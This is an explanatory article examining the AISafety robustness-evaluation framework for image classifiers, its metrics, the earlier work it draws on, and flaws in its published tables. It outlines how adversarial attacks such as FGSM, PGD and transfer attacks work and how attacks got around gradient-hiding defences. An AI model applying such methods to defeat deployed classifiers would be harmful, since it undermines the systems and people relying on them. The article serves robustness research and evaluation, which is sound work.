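# The AISafety framework for evaluating the robustness of deep learning models

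## What problem was the framework meant to solve?

The AISafety framework is a set of 23 measurements for judging the robustness of an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a category. A classifier is robust if its answers stay correct when an attacker tampers with the picture, or when blur, snow or sensor noise degrades it. Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu and colleagues proposed the measurements in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) and released AISafety, an open platform that computes them. Most researchers at the time judged robustness by accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly. The paper argues that this number gives too little information about a model's robustness.

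### Adversarial examples, attacks and corruptions

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A common illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and an altered copy that it labels wrongly, though the two look identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that images altered to fool one network often fool others, even networks trained on different pictures.

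Liu and colleagues use the standard formal definition. Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. An altered image $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{adv}\| \leq \epsilon .$$

The left-hand condition means the model gets the altered image wrong. The right-hand condition limits the size of the change to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Without a budget, the definition would be useless because an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a bus.

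The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The l1 norm adds up the changes to all the pixels, the l2 norm takes their Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An l-infinity budget lets an attacker alter every pixel by a tiny amount, while an l1 budget allows larger changes if they are concentrated in a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by up to 8.

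*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Since $n$ runs into the thousands, the score can change a lot even when the shift in each pixel is invisible. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient, which gives the direction of pixel change that most increases the model's error, and then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in a single step according to the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits,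 one network misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM had altered, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM is a white-box attack that uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made another white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard. PGD takes many small steps instead of FGSM's single large one, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the budget. A black-box attack has no access to the model's internals. It can query the model and observe the outputs, or it can build adversarial examples on another model and reuse them, which is called a transfer attack. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so it should succeed at least as often.

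The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The expression in brackets is the largest error $L$ that an attacker can cause with a change $\delta$ within the budget. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that error small. In practice, PGD searches for $\delta$. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks tested and 64% under transfer attacks. That was a record at the time, but the network still misclassified more than half of the images under the white-box attacks.

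Corruptions are degradations that no attacker chose. Robustness to them is usually measured by a model's average accuracy over many kinds of corruption, whereas adversarial tests measure the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test sets. They found that one adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still helped considerably against everyday perturbations, so a model can evidently have one kind of robustness without the other.

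### Why defences kept failing

A defence fails if any change to an image within the permitted limit fools the model. Researchers can't try every possible change, so they run a particular attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that this count gives only an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack. A weak attack fools the model on few images and so makes it look more robust than it is.

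Many published evaluations relied on weak attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) criticised the practice of testing defences with FGSM alone, because its inventors had designed it to illustrate a point about linearity, not to test defences seriously. They also warned against testing a model with the same attack used to train it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed how much the choice of attack could affect results. Using gradient-free optimisation methods as attacks, they cut the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero.

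Some defences failed more subtly, by hiding the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. If a defence rounds off pixel values or randomly rescales the image before classifying it, the gradient becomes useless or misleading. PGD then finds no adversarial examples, and the model appears robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks broke six completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's own paper had set.

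Their main technique targets defences that pass the image through some operation $g$ that blocks gradients but leaves the image looking much the same. The attacker runs $g$ normally when computing the model's answer, but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but good enough over many steps. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Four of the seven defences, tested on their own, dropped to 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

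Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a model's gradient is hidden. For example, black-box attacks may succeed more often than white-box ones, or allowing larger perturbations may not raise the success rate. Either result suggests that the white-box attack is not working properly.

The pattern continued after 2018. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a later study that examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all. The paper concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

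### The authors' diagnosis

Liu and colleagues blame this arms race on incomplete evaluation. Most studies, they write, report only classification accuracy against one attack at one budget, or the attack's success rate, which is similar information. Both measures depend only on the model's outputs. They show whether the final answer was right, but not how confident the model was, how near the image lay to the decision boundary (the surface in input space at which the predicted class changes), or what happened in the layers between input and output. Two models with equal accuracy could differ in all of these respects. Liu and colleagues conclude that the field needs better metrics, which would expose the limitations of a defence.

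The history supports only part of this. In the cases that Athalye and colleagues studied, accuracy under attack was a good quantity to measure, but the defenders had overestimated it because their attacks were too weak. Stronger attacks corrected the error without any new metric. Liu and colleagues are aware of this problem. They cite hidden gradients as an example of bad evaluation, and they test with both white-box and black-box attacks. But their distinctive claim is that even a correctly measured accuracy leaves out useful information about a model. Broken defences are not evidence for that claim, which would need experiments showing that the additional metrics disagree with accuracy and that the disagreement is meaningful.

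### What already existed

The closest predecessor was DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Xiang Ling and colleagues presented in 2019. The project's page, DeepSec's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, 13 defences, 10 metrics for the attacks and 5 for a defence's effect on a model's ordinary performance. Carlini (2019) criticised the platform harshly in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*. He pointed out that it built its attacks on an undefended model and replayed them against the defended ones, so its supposedly white-box results were really transfer results. It also averaged results over attacks, as if an adversary would pick a method at random rather than use whichever works best. Some of the perturbation budgets were large enough to turn any image solid grey. Some of the code was also faulty. DEEPSEC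 reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on MNIST, while Carlini got 66% on the same model.

The critique of DEEPSEC matters for AISafety because Liu and colleagues took several of their metrics from that platform. Their 2021 survey of earlier work describes DEEPSEC but doesn't mention the critique. Using the same metrics doesn't mean repeating the faulty experiments, but the episode shows that an evaluation can include many attacks and metrics and still run them badly.

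By contrast, the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues offers advice without a platform. In its checklist, they advise researchers to state a threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do) and, above all, to design attacks against the specific defence, since standard attacks at default settings may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. They recommend at least one attack that needs no gradients, plus a transfer attack. For defences presented as general, they add tests with rotations, common corruptions and random noise. The AISafety paper made the same case for testing with varied attacks and corruptions two years later.

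The complaint about looking only at outputs also had a precedent in software engineering. Programmers judge a set of tests partly by coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to neural networks in *DeepGauge*. They called it "superficial" to measure quality from output alone, and proposed criteria for neuron coverage, the share of a network's possible neuron activity that a set of test images triggers. These criteria assess the test images rather than the model, so high coverage suggests a thorough test but doesn't show whether the model passed it.

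RobustBench, a public leaderboard, addressed the problem of weak attacks by evaluating every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks run one after another, each on the images that survived the previous ones. Croce and colleagues fixed the budgets in advance and excluded types of model on which standard attacks are unreliable, such as those with random components. The criticism of reporting only one number does not really fit RobustBench. It ranks models by a single accuracy figure, but it has separate rankings for l2 attacks and for corruptions, and the accompanying paper also studies calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), fairness and privacy leakage. The 2021 version of the AISafety paper leaves RobustBench out of its survey, while the 2022 version cites it. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used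 standardised benchmark of its kind, though it lacks undefended models for comparison.

According to the AISafety paper, earlier work mainly built libraries of attacks and defences, and did not examine several aspects of a model under different kinds of noise. This describes DEEPSEC reasonably well, as it does a 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues that had 15 attacks, 16 defences and just 2 metrics. It fits the checklist and DeepGauge poorly, because neither is a library of attacks and defences. It would be fairer to say that most of the parts existed and nobody had put them together. Most entries in the paper's own table of metrics cite an earlier source, which supports this view.

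### The paper's versions and scope

The January 2021 manuscript has eight authors, most of whom worked at Beihang University in Beijing. Aishan Liu is first author and Xianglong Liu is corresponding author. In the November 2022 revision, submitted to the journal *Pattern Recognition*, Jun Guo is first author, Aishan Liu and Xianglong Liu are the corresponding authors, and coauthors from the China Electronics Standardization Institute have joined. The journal published the article, *A comprehensive evaluation framework for deep model robustness*, in volume 137, dated May 2023. The 2021 abstract names two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house-number images of SVHN, and the published abstract adds ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

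Aishan Liu is an associate professor at Beihang University who works on AI safety and security, including adversarial examples and the testing of AI systems. Liu received a doctorate there in 2021, with Xianglong Liu as one of two supervisors.

The framework covers only image classification, where it tests models against norm-bounded attacks and a range of corruptions. Norm-bounded attacks are artificial, since a real attacker need not stay within an l2 budget. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the practice, arguing that a model that fails under these simplified conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. However, passing these tests guarantees little about a model's robustness under other conditions.

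Liu and colleagues divide their metrics into those that measure the test data and those that measure the model. They measure the data because a robustness score depends on the images used to compute it. Images that exercise only a small part of the network may miss its faults, and images with obvious tampering are poor adversarial examples. The data metrics therefore measure neuron coverage and how visible the changes are. The model metrics cover behaviour and what they call structure. Behaviour means the model's outputs on clean, attacked and corrupted images. Structure includes the decision boundary, the stability of the model's error under noise, and the responses of individual neurons.

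## What do the metrics measure, and how are they calculated?

Besides DeepGauge, DEEPSEC and the corruption tests of Hendrycks and Dietterich, Liu and colleagues credit three sources for their metrics: work by Luo and colleagues (2018) on attacks that people can't easily see; work by Do, Hui and colleagues (2005) on prediction confidence; and SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look. Three metrics of model structure come from Aishan Liu's earlier papers: EBD and noise insensitivity from a 2019 paper on training with adversarial noise by Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu and others, and neuron sensitivity from a 2021 paper by Chongzhi Zhang, Aishan Liu and others.

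In the table below, "better" means a better set of test images for the first six metrics and a better model for the rest.

| Metric | What it measures | Better | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNCov | Share of the neurons' normal output ranges that the test images reach | higher | DeepGauge |
| NBCov | Share of the regions above and below those ranges that they reach | higher | DeepGauge |
| SNACov | Share of the regions above those ranges that they reach | higher | DeepGauge |
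| ALDp | Size of the change relative to the image | lower | DEEPSEC |
| ASS | Similarity of the original and altered images | higher | SSIM |
| PSD | Size of the change, weighted by its visibility at each pixel | lower | Luo and colleagues |
| CA | Accuracy on clean images | higher | none cited |
| AAW | Accuracy under white-box attack | higher | none cited |
| AAB | Accuracy under black-box attack | higher | none cited |
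| ACAC | Confidence in the wrong answer when an attack succeeds | lower | Do, Hui and colleagues |
| ACTC | Confidence in the right answer under attack | higher | Do, Hui and colleagues |
| NTE | Lead of the wrong answer over the runner-up | lower | Luo and colleagues |
| mCE | Error on corrupted images | lower | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| RmCE | Error on corrupted images beyond the clean error | lower | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
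| mFR | How often small changes in noise flip the answer | lower | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| CAV | Change in clean accuracy due to a defence | higher | DEEPSEC |
| CRR | Share of images that only the defended model gets right | higher | DEEPSEC |
| CSR | Share of images that only the undefended model gets right | lower | DEEPSEC |
| CCV | Change in confidence on images that both get right | lower | DEEPSEC |
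| COS | Change in the full set of output probabilities on those images | lower | DEEPSEC |
| EBD | Distance to the decision boundary in random directions | higher | Aishan Liu and others |
| EBD-2 | Steps that an attack needs to cross the boundary | higher | none cited |
| Noise insensitivity | Change in the model's error per unit of noise | lower | Aishan Liu and others |
| Neuron sensitivity | Change in a neuron's output under attack | lower | Zhang, Aishan Liu and others |
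| Neuron uncertainty | Variance of a neuron's output | lower | none cited |

The paper gives the number of metrics as 23, but its table lists 25 (CRR and CSR share one of the 24 rows). One sentence in the 2021 version gives the number as 32. The experiments in that version also report another coverage metric, TKNCov, which the paper doesn't define. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, define it as the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test image.

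### Coverage and visibility

The coverage metrics compare a neuron's outputs on the test images with its outputs on the training images. Suppose that one neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 during training. KMNCov, or k-multisection neuron coverage, cuts this range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the test images reach. With *k* = 5, the sections run from 0 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on. Five test images that produce outputs of 1.2, 1.9, 4.5, 9.3 and 11 reach three of the five sections, so the neuron's coverage is 60%. For a whole network with a set of neurons $N$, the formula is

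$$\mathrm{KMNCov} = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} c_n}{k \times |N|},$$

where $c_n$ is the number of neuron $n$'s sections that at least one test image reaches.

The result depends on *k*, the number of sections. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of coverage on the language model Llama-2 and got 98.9% with 10 sections but 87.5% with 100, using the same texts. A KMNCov figure therefore means little without its *k*, and figures from papers with different settings aren't comparable. The 2022 version of the AISafety paper uses 100 sections.

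In the example, the output of 11 lies outside the training range, so it does not count toward KMNCov. NBCov (neuron boundary coverage) and SNACov (strong neuron activation coverage) count only such outputs. Every neuron has one region above its training range and one below. NBCov is the share of all these regions that the test images reach, and SNACov is the share of the upper regions alone. The example neuron scores 50% on NBCov and 100% on SNACov. NBCov is the average of SNACov and the equivalent figure for the lower regions, so half of it repeats the information in SNACov.

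Liu and colleagues interpret high boundary coverage in two ways. They introduce it as a property of the test images, so a high value means a thorough test. In the 2022 version of the paper, they also treat it as a sign of a weak model, presumably because an attack has pushed the model's neurons far from their usual behaviour. These interpretations conflict in practice. If the same attack gives higher NBCov on one model than on another, the first model may have had the harder test or may be less robust, and NBCov alone isn't enough to tell which.

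The visibility metrics are simpler and measure how noticeable the change to an image is. ALDp divides the size of the change by the size of the original image, both measured in a chosen norm. ASS averages the SSIM scores between each original image and its changed version. PSD divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the surrounding pixels, so a change to clear sky counts for more than the same change to grass, where the texture hides it. Yan and colleagues argue that visibility matters in a robustness test because a model's failure on an obviously mangled image is no more evidence of poor quality than a program's failure on input that violates its stated requirements.

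### Accuracy, confidence and corruption

CA, AAW and AAB are ordinary accuracy figures, on clean images, under white-box attack and under black-box attack. However, the paper's formula for AAW counts the attacked images that the model gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{AAW} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(f(\mathcal{A}(x_i)) \neq y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x_i)$ is the attacked version of image $x_i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The formula for AAW, like the paper's description of it in words, gives the share of images that the model gets wrong. But the paper defines AAB, which it calls similar, as the share that the model gets right, and the results tables report accuracy for both. The undefended CIFAR-10 model, for example, scores 0.0 under l-infinity PGD, which would be a perfect result if the number were an error rate. Anyone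 who implements AAW from the formula will get 100% minus the published figure.

ACAC, ACTC and NTE use the probabilities that the model assigns to each class. Suppose that, after an attack on a picture of a cat, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. This picture contributes 0.7 to ACAC (confidence in the adversarial class), 0.2 to ACTC (confidence in the true class) and 0.5 to NTE (noise tolerance estimation), the gap between the top two classes. NTE measures how much more noise the adversarial example could tolerate before its label changed again, so a high value is bad for the model. When the true class has the second-highest probability, as it does here, NTE is the difference between the other two numbers. The 2021 version also gets two of these formulas wrong. Its ACAC formula uses the probability of the true class, and its NTE formula starts from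 the class that the model predicted before the attack. Yan and colleagues' formulas for both metrics use the class that the model wrongly predicts after the attack, which matches Liu and colleagues' descriptions in words.

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared a model's error on corrupted images with that of a baseline network, but Liu and colleagues drop the baseline from mean corruption error (mCE). They add up the model's error rates over the severity levels of each corruption and then average over the types of corruption. The relative version, RmCE, is mCE minus the model's error on clean images. Since the clean error is 100% minus CA, RmCE adds no information beyond mCE and CA. The mean flip rate (mFR) separately measures how stable predictions are across sequences in which the noise changes slightly from one frame to the next. It is the number of times the predicted class changes between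 neighbouring frames, divided by the same count for a baseline model.

### The cost of a defence

A defence can make a model worse on ordinary images. CAV is the defended model's clean accuracy minus the undefended model's. CRR is the share of images that the defence corrects, and CSR is the share that it spoils. On all other images the two models are both right or both wrong, which has no effect on the difference in accuracy. It follows that

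$$\mathrm{CAV} = \mathrm{CRR} - \mathrm{CSR}.$$

The 2021 version's results confirm that CAV equals CRR minus CSR. On CIFAR-10, PAT (adversarial training with PGD) has a CRR of 1.7 and a CSR of 13.7, and 1.7 − 13.7 = −12.0, which is the CAV in the table. The equation holds for all eight combinations of defence and dataset. CAV therefore adds no information once a paper has reported CRR and CSR. Those two are worth reporting because a defence that corrects errors on 10% of images and causes errors on another 10% that were classified correctly would have a CAV of zero.

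This redundancy can be used to check the tables. CAV should also equal the difference between the clean accuracies that the paper reports elsewhere, and it does for five of the six defended models across the two tables. The exception is TRADES, another variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is 85.8% with TRADES and 93.4% without any defence, a difference of −7.6 points, but the reported CAV is −13.6. Either one of the figures is wrong or the tables describe different models.

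CCV and COS cover only images that both models classify correctly. CCV is the average change in the probability of the correct class. COS compares the whole set of class probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. COS stands for "classification output stability", but a higher value means less stability.

### Model structure

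EBD, the empirical boundary distance, is an estimate of how far an image can move before the model changes its answer. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, so a CIFAR-10 picture, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a set $V$ of random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Move the image along each direction until the predicted class changes, and record the distance.
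3. Keep the shortest of these distances as $d_i$.
4. Average over the $n$ images.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{EBD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = \min_{v \in V} \phi_i(v),$$

where $\phi_i(v)$ is the distance that image $i$ travels along direction $v$. If the answer changes after distances of 12, 7 and 30 in three directions, then $d_i$ is 7.

EBD tries only random directions, which in 3,072 dimensions will usually miss the one where the boundary is closest, so it overestimates the shortest distance, perhaps by a lot. To address this, EBD-2 uses an attack such as BIM, a close relative of PGD, to push the image towards each of the other classes, and counts the steps until the model's prediction changes. But EBD-2 depends on gradients, so a defence that hides its gradient could score well just because the attack makes slow progress. EBD would be unaffected because it needs only the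 model's predictions.

Noise insensitivity compares the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) on a clean image $x_i$ with its loss on several noisy copies $\mu_{ij}$. The noise may be an attack, blur or random noise, within a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel. For $n$ images with $m$ copies each,

$$I_f(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|\ell_f(x_i \mid y_i) - \ell_f(\mu_{ij} \mid y_i)|}{\|x_i - \mu_{ij}\|_\infty}.$$

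If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when the largest pixel change is 0.03, that copy contributes 0.6 / 0.03 = 20. Despite the metric's name, a low value means an insensitive model. Liu and colleagues relate the metric to the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a function's output can change with its input. But their formula averages over sampled noise, so the result can be low even if the loss rises steeply in a few directions.

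Neuron sensitivity applies a similar comparison inside the network. For the $m$-th neuron in layer $l$, whose output is $f_{l,m}$, it measures the average difference between the outputs on each clean image $x_i$ and its adversarial counterpart $x_i'$:

$$\sigma(f_{l,m}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\|f_{l,m}(x_i) - f_{l,m}(x_i')\|_1}{\dim f_{l,m}(x_i)}.$$

The division is necessary because a "neuron" in an image network often produces a grid of numbers, and larger grids would otherwise score higher. The metric can help locate the layers where a small change in the image grows into a large one. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the scale of a neuron's output is partly arbitrary. In many networks, halving every output in a layer and doubling the weights applied to those outputs would leave the predictions unchanged but halve the layer's neuron sensitivity.

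Neuron uncertainty is the variance of a neuron's output, averaged over images. The formula doesn't specify what the variance is taken over. A fixed network gives the same output each time it processes the same image, so the variance must be over something other than repeated runs, such as the positions in the neuron's grid.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, a simpler metric than KMNCov that measures the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. It argued that neuron coverage measures a test's thoroughness far better than code coverage does. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Researchers then began to generate test images to raise coverage, hoping to find more faults.

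Researchers soon questioned the value of coverage criteria. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage tests had found faults mainly because their makers were searching for adversarial examples, not because of the coverage itself. Dong, Liu and colleagues, a team with no members in common with AISafety's, examined 100 models in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 models on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and retrained each with adversarial examples from three different attacks. They then compared eight coverage criteria with two estimates of robustness that don't depend on a particular attack. They found limited correlation, and raising coverage did not help make models more robust.

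Yan and colleagues tested KMNCov, NBCov, SNACov and other coverage criteria. They began with an ordinary training set and added adversarial examples in ten rounds of 250, each time choosing the ones that raised coverage most. Coverage rose as the training set grew, but the robustness of the trained models did not rise correspondingly. All the correlations between coverage and eleven measures of attacks lay between −0.4 and 0.4. Eight of those measures are also in AISafety (ACAC, ACTC, NTE, ASS, PSD, and ALDp in three norms), so the study comes close to directly testing whether the framework's coverage metrics agree with its attack metrics.

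Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, asked whether test images with higher coverage reveal more faults. They modified two standard attacks to also spread activity more evenly over each layer's neurons, which raises coverage, and used them to build 2,095 test sets of 100 images for eight models. Only 2 of 64 correlations between coverage and the attack's success rate were both positive and strong, and 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

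Some of this is unsurprising, because an attack that must also raise coverage can't devote every change to fooling the model. The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage goal to 35% when that goal was weighted most heavily. The experiment also used DeepXplore's original measure rather than KMNCov. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they don't call it useless.

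The 2021 version of the AISafety paper cites none of these four critical studies, two of which had appeared only two months earlier. Later work has also given little support to a link between neuron coverage and robustness. In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) rewarded high coverage during training, using a new coverage measure suited to gradient methods. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 13% to 28%, compared with 71% for ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training against a version of PGD designed to increase coverage as well reached only 34%.

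These results count most against using boundary coverage to show whether a model is weak. They matter less if coverage only checks the test images, the role Liu and colleagues first give it. In that role, the older criteria have an advantage over Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion that measures how much neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise Neural Coverage in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. If two test inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, reduces it to 62.5, so a larger test appears to cover less. Adding images can't lower KMNCov, NBCov or SNACov, which have a maximum of 100%. But Kim and colleagues also insist that coverage differs from diversity, and a measure with these properties needn't predict faults well.

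In 2026 experiments, Ren and colleagues tested that last point on language models rather than image classifiers. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets, one with harmless noise that left the answers unchanged and one with adversarial changes that made the answers wrong. Adding either set raised coverage by nearly the same amount. For NBCov on encoder models such as BERT, the increase was 19.3 percentage points with harmless noise and 19.8 with adversarial examples. Across all the criteria, the adversarial examples added only 0.32% more coverage than the noise did. Most of the increase evidently came from the texts being new, whether or not they caused errors. Coverage was a better measure of variety, rising with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance of categories in 30. Low coverage may therefore indicate that a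 test set is narrow, but high coverage is poor evidence that the set contains the inputs on which a model fails.

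## What did the experiments find, and do the tables support the conclusions?

The two versions of the AISafety paper report different experiments. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested a fairly large network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and an older design, VGG-16, on SVHN's house-number images. The main text of the 2022 version covers ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the deeper ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

The 2022 experiments compare undefended models with five variants of adversarial training. SAT trains on images altered by FGSM's single step, and PAT on images altered by PGD. TRADES and ALP add a penalty when the model responds differently to an image and its attacked copy. AWP also disturbs the network's weights during training, so that its robustness doesn't depend on their exact values. Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models with five white-box attacks, including AutoAttack and a version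 of PGD for each of the three norms. They also ran black-box attacks, some transferred from another model.

The table below gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The last column gives RobustBench's figures for the same methods on larger networks.

| Model | AISafety paper, 2022 (ResNet-18) | RobustBench (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 34.5% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 35.5% | 53.1% |
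| AWP | 50.3% | 56.2% |

Both columns rank the methods in the same order, but AWP loses about 6 points on the smaller network, while TRADES loses almost 18. A smaller network alone would not obviously hurt TRADES three times as much as AWP, so the TRADES model in the AISafety paper may have been poorly trained.

### Results that hold up

On ImageNet, no defence in the 2022 version kept more than 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training can do much better on ImageNet, so this result is specific to the models tested. In 2023 Singh, Croce and Hein reported ImageNet models, including a ResNet-50, with 28% to 56% accuracy under l-infinity attack. The main text of the 2022 version doesn't state its perturbation budgets, so a reader can't tell whether the models were weak or the budgets were unusually large.

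The experiments also show that transfer attacks alone can make an ordinary network look fairly robust. The undefended ImageNet model kept 70.6% accuracy when Liu and colleagues attacked it with l-infinity PGD images made on another model. When PGD could use the model's own gradients, accuracy was 0.0%.

The 2021 results make the same point more sharply, since there the transfer attack also put the defences in the wrong order. These are the accuracies under l-infinity PGD in that version:

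| Model | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, transfer | SVHN, white-box | SVHN, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 69.1% | 3.6% | 79.1% |
| SAT | 26.2% | 86.3% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| PAT | 37.7% | 81.1% | 44.9% | 89.5% |
| TRADES | 47.7% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 87.1% |

On both datasets, the transfer test reverses the white-box ranking of the three defences. The transferred images were such weak attacks that the test mostly measured accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the transfer attack lowered PAT's accuracy by only 0.3 points from 81.4% on clean images.

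NATTACK, an attack that queries the model instead of using its gradients, was much more informative. On CIFAR-10 it left PAT with 38.0% accuracy and TRADES with 46.7%. Both figures are within about a point of the white-box results, which is reasonable evidence that these defences don't work merely by hiding gradients. But a gradient-free attack isn't necessarily a strong test, since SPSA, another such attack, left TRADES with 76.6%.

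### Conclusions that the tables contradict

Three conclusions in the 2022 version don't fit its own results.

Liu and colleagues describe TRADES as the most robust defence on CIFAR-10, but AWP beats it by 14.8 points under AutoAttack, and ALP beats it under all five white-box attacks.

The paper also claims that models trained against l-infinity attacks are weak against l1 and l2 attacks. This is not true of PAT on CIFAR-10, where it kept 71.7% accuracy under l1 PGD and 52.3% under l2 PGD, but 35.1% under the l-infinity attack it was trained to resist. The claim does hold for PAT on ImageNet, where its accuracy was lower against l1 and l2 than against l-infinity.

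Finally, they conclude that l-infinity attacks make the least visible changes. But for the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the l-infinity images were on average 95.2% similar to the originals, while the l1 images were 99.9% similar.

All three conclusions are easier to understand alongside the 2021 tables. The 2021 version tested neither AWP nor ALP, and TRADES did have the highest accuracy under white-box l-infinity PGD. Every model scored about 10% or less under l1 and l2 PGD. The l1 images had a similarity of only 0.6% and the l2 images about 28%, compared with 92.8% for l-infinity. The authors most likely replaced the experiments and kept some of the old text, though this is an inference from how well the old conclusions match the old tables.

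The 2021 tables don't fully support the claims either. Liu and colleagues wrote that TRADES was best against almost all white-box and black-box attacks, but on SVHN it was best against only two of ten.

The comparison between norms has a worse problem. Under l1 PGD on CIFAR-10, every model, defended or not, scored between 10.0% and 10.4%, about what guessing would get with ten classes. A good attack on an undefended model should reduce accuracy to about zero, because it pushes each image towards a wrong answer. Chance accuracy suggests that the attack destroyed the images.

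The paper's own measurements confirm that something went wrong. Its stated budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 0.03 for l-infinity, presumably with pixel values between 0 and 1. FGSM shifts each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.03, which is a change with a Euclidean length of

$$0.03 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.66 .$$

The paper reports that FGSM changes were about 0.062 of the length of the original image. Dividing the length of an FGSM change, 1.66, by this ratio gives a typical image length of about 27. An l2 change of 0.5 should therefore be about 2% of the image's length, but the paper reports 51%. For l1, a budget of 12 allows a Euclidean length of at most √12 ≈ 3.5, reached by changing twelve values by the full 1.0 each. That is 13% of the image's length, but the paper reports 110%.

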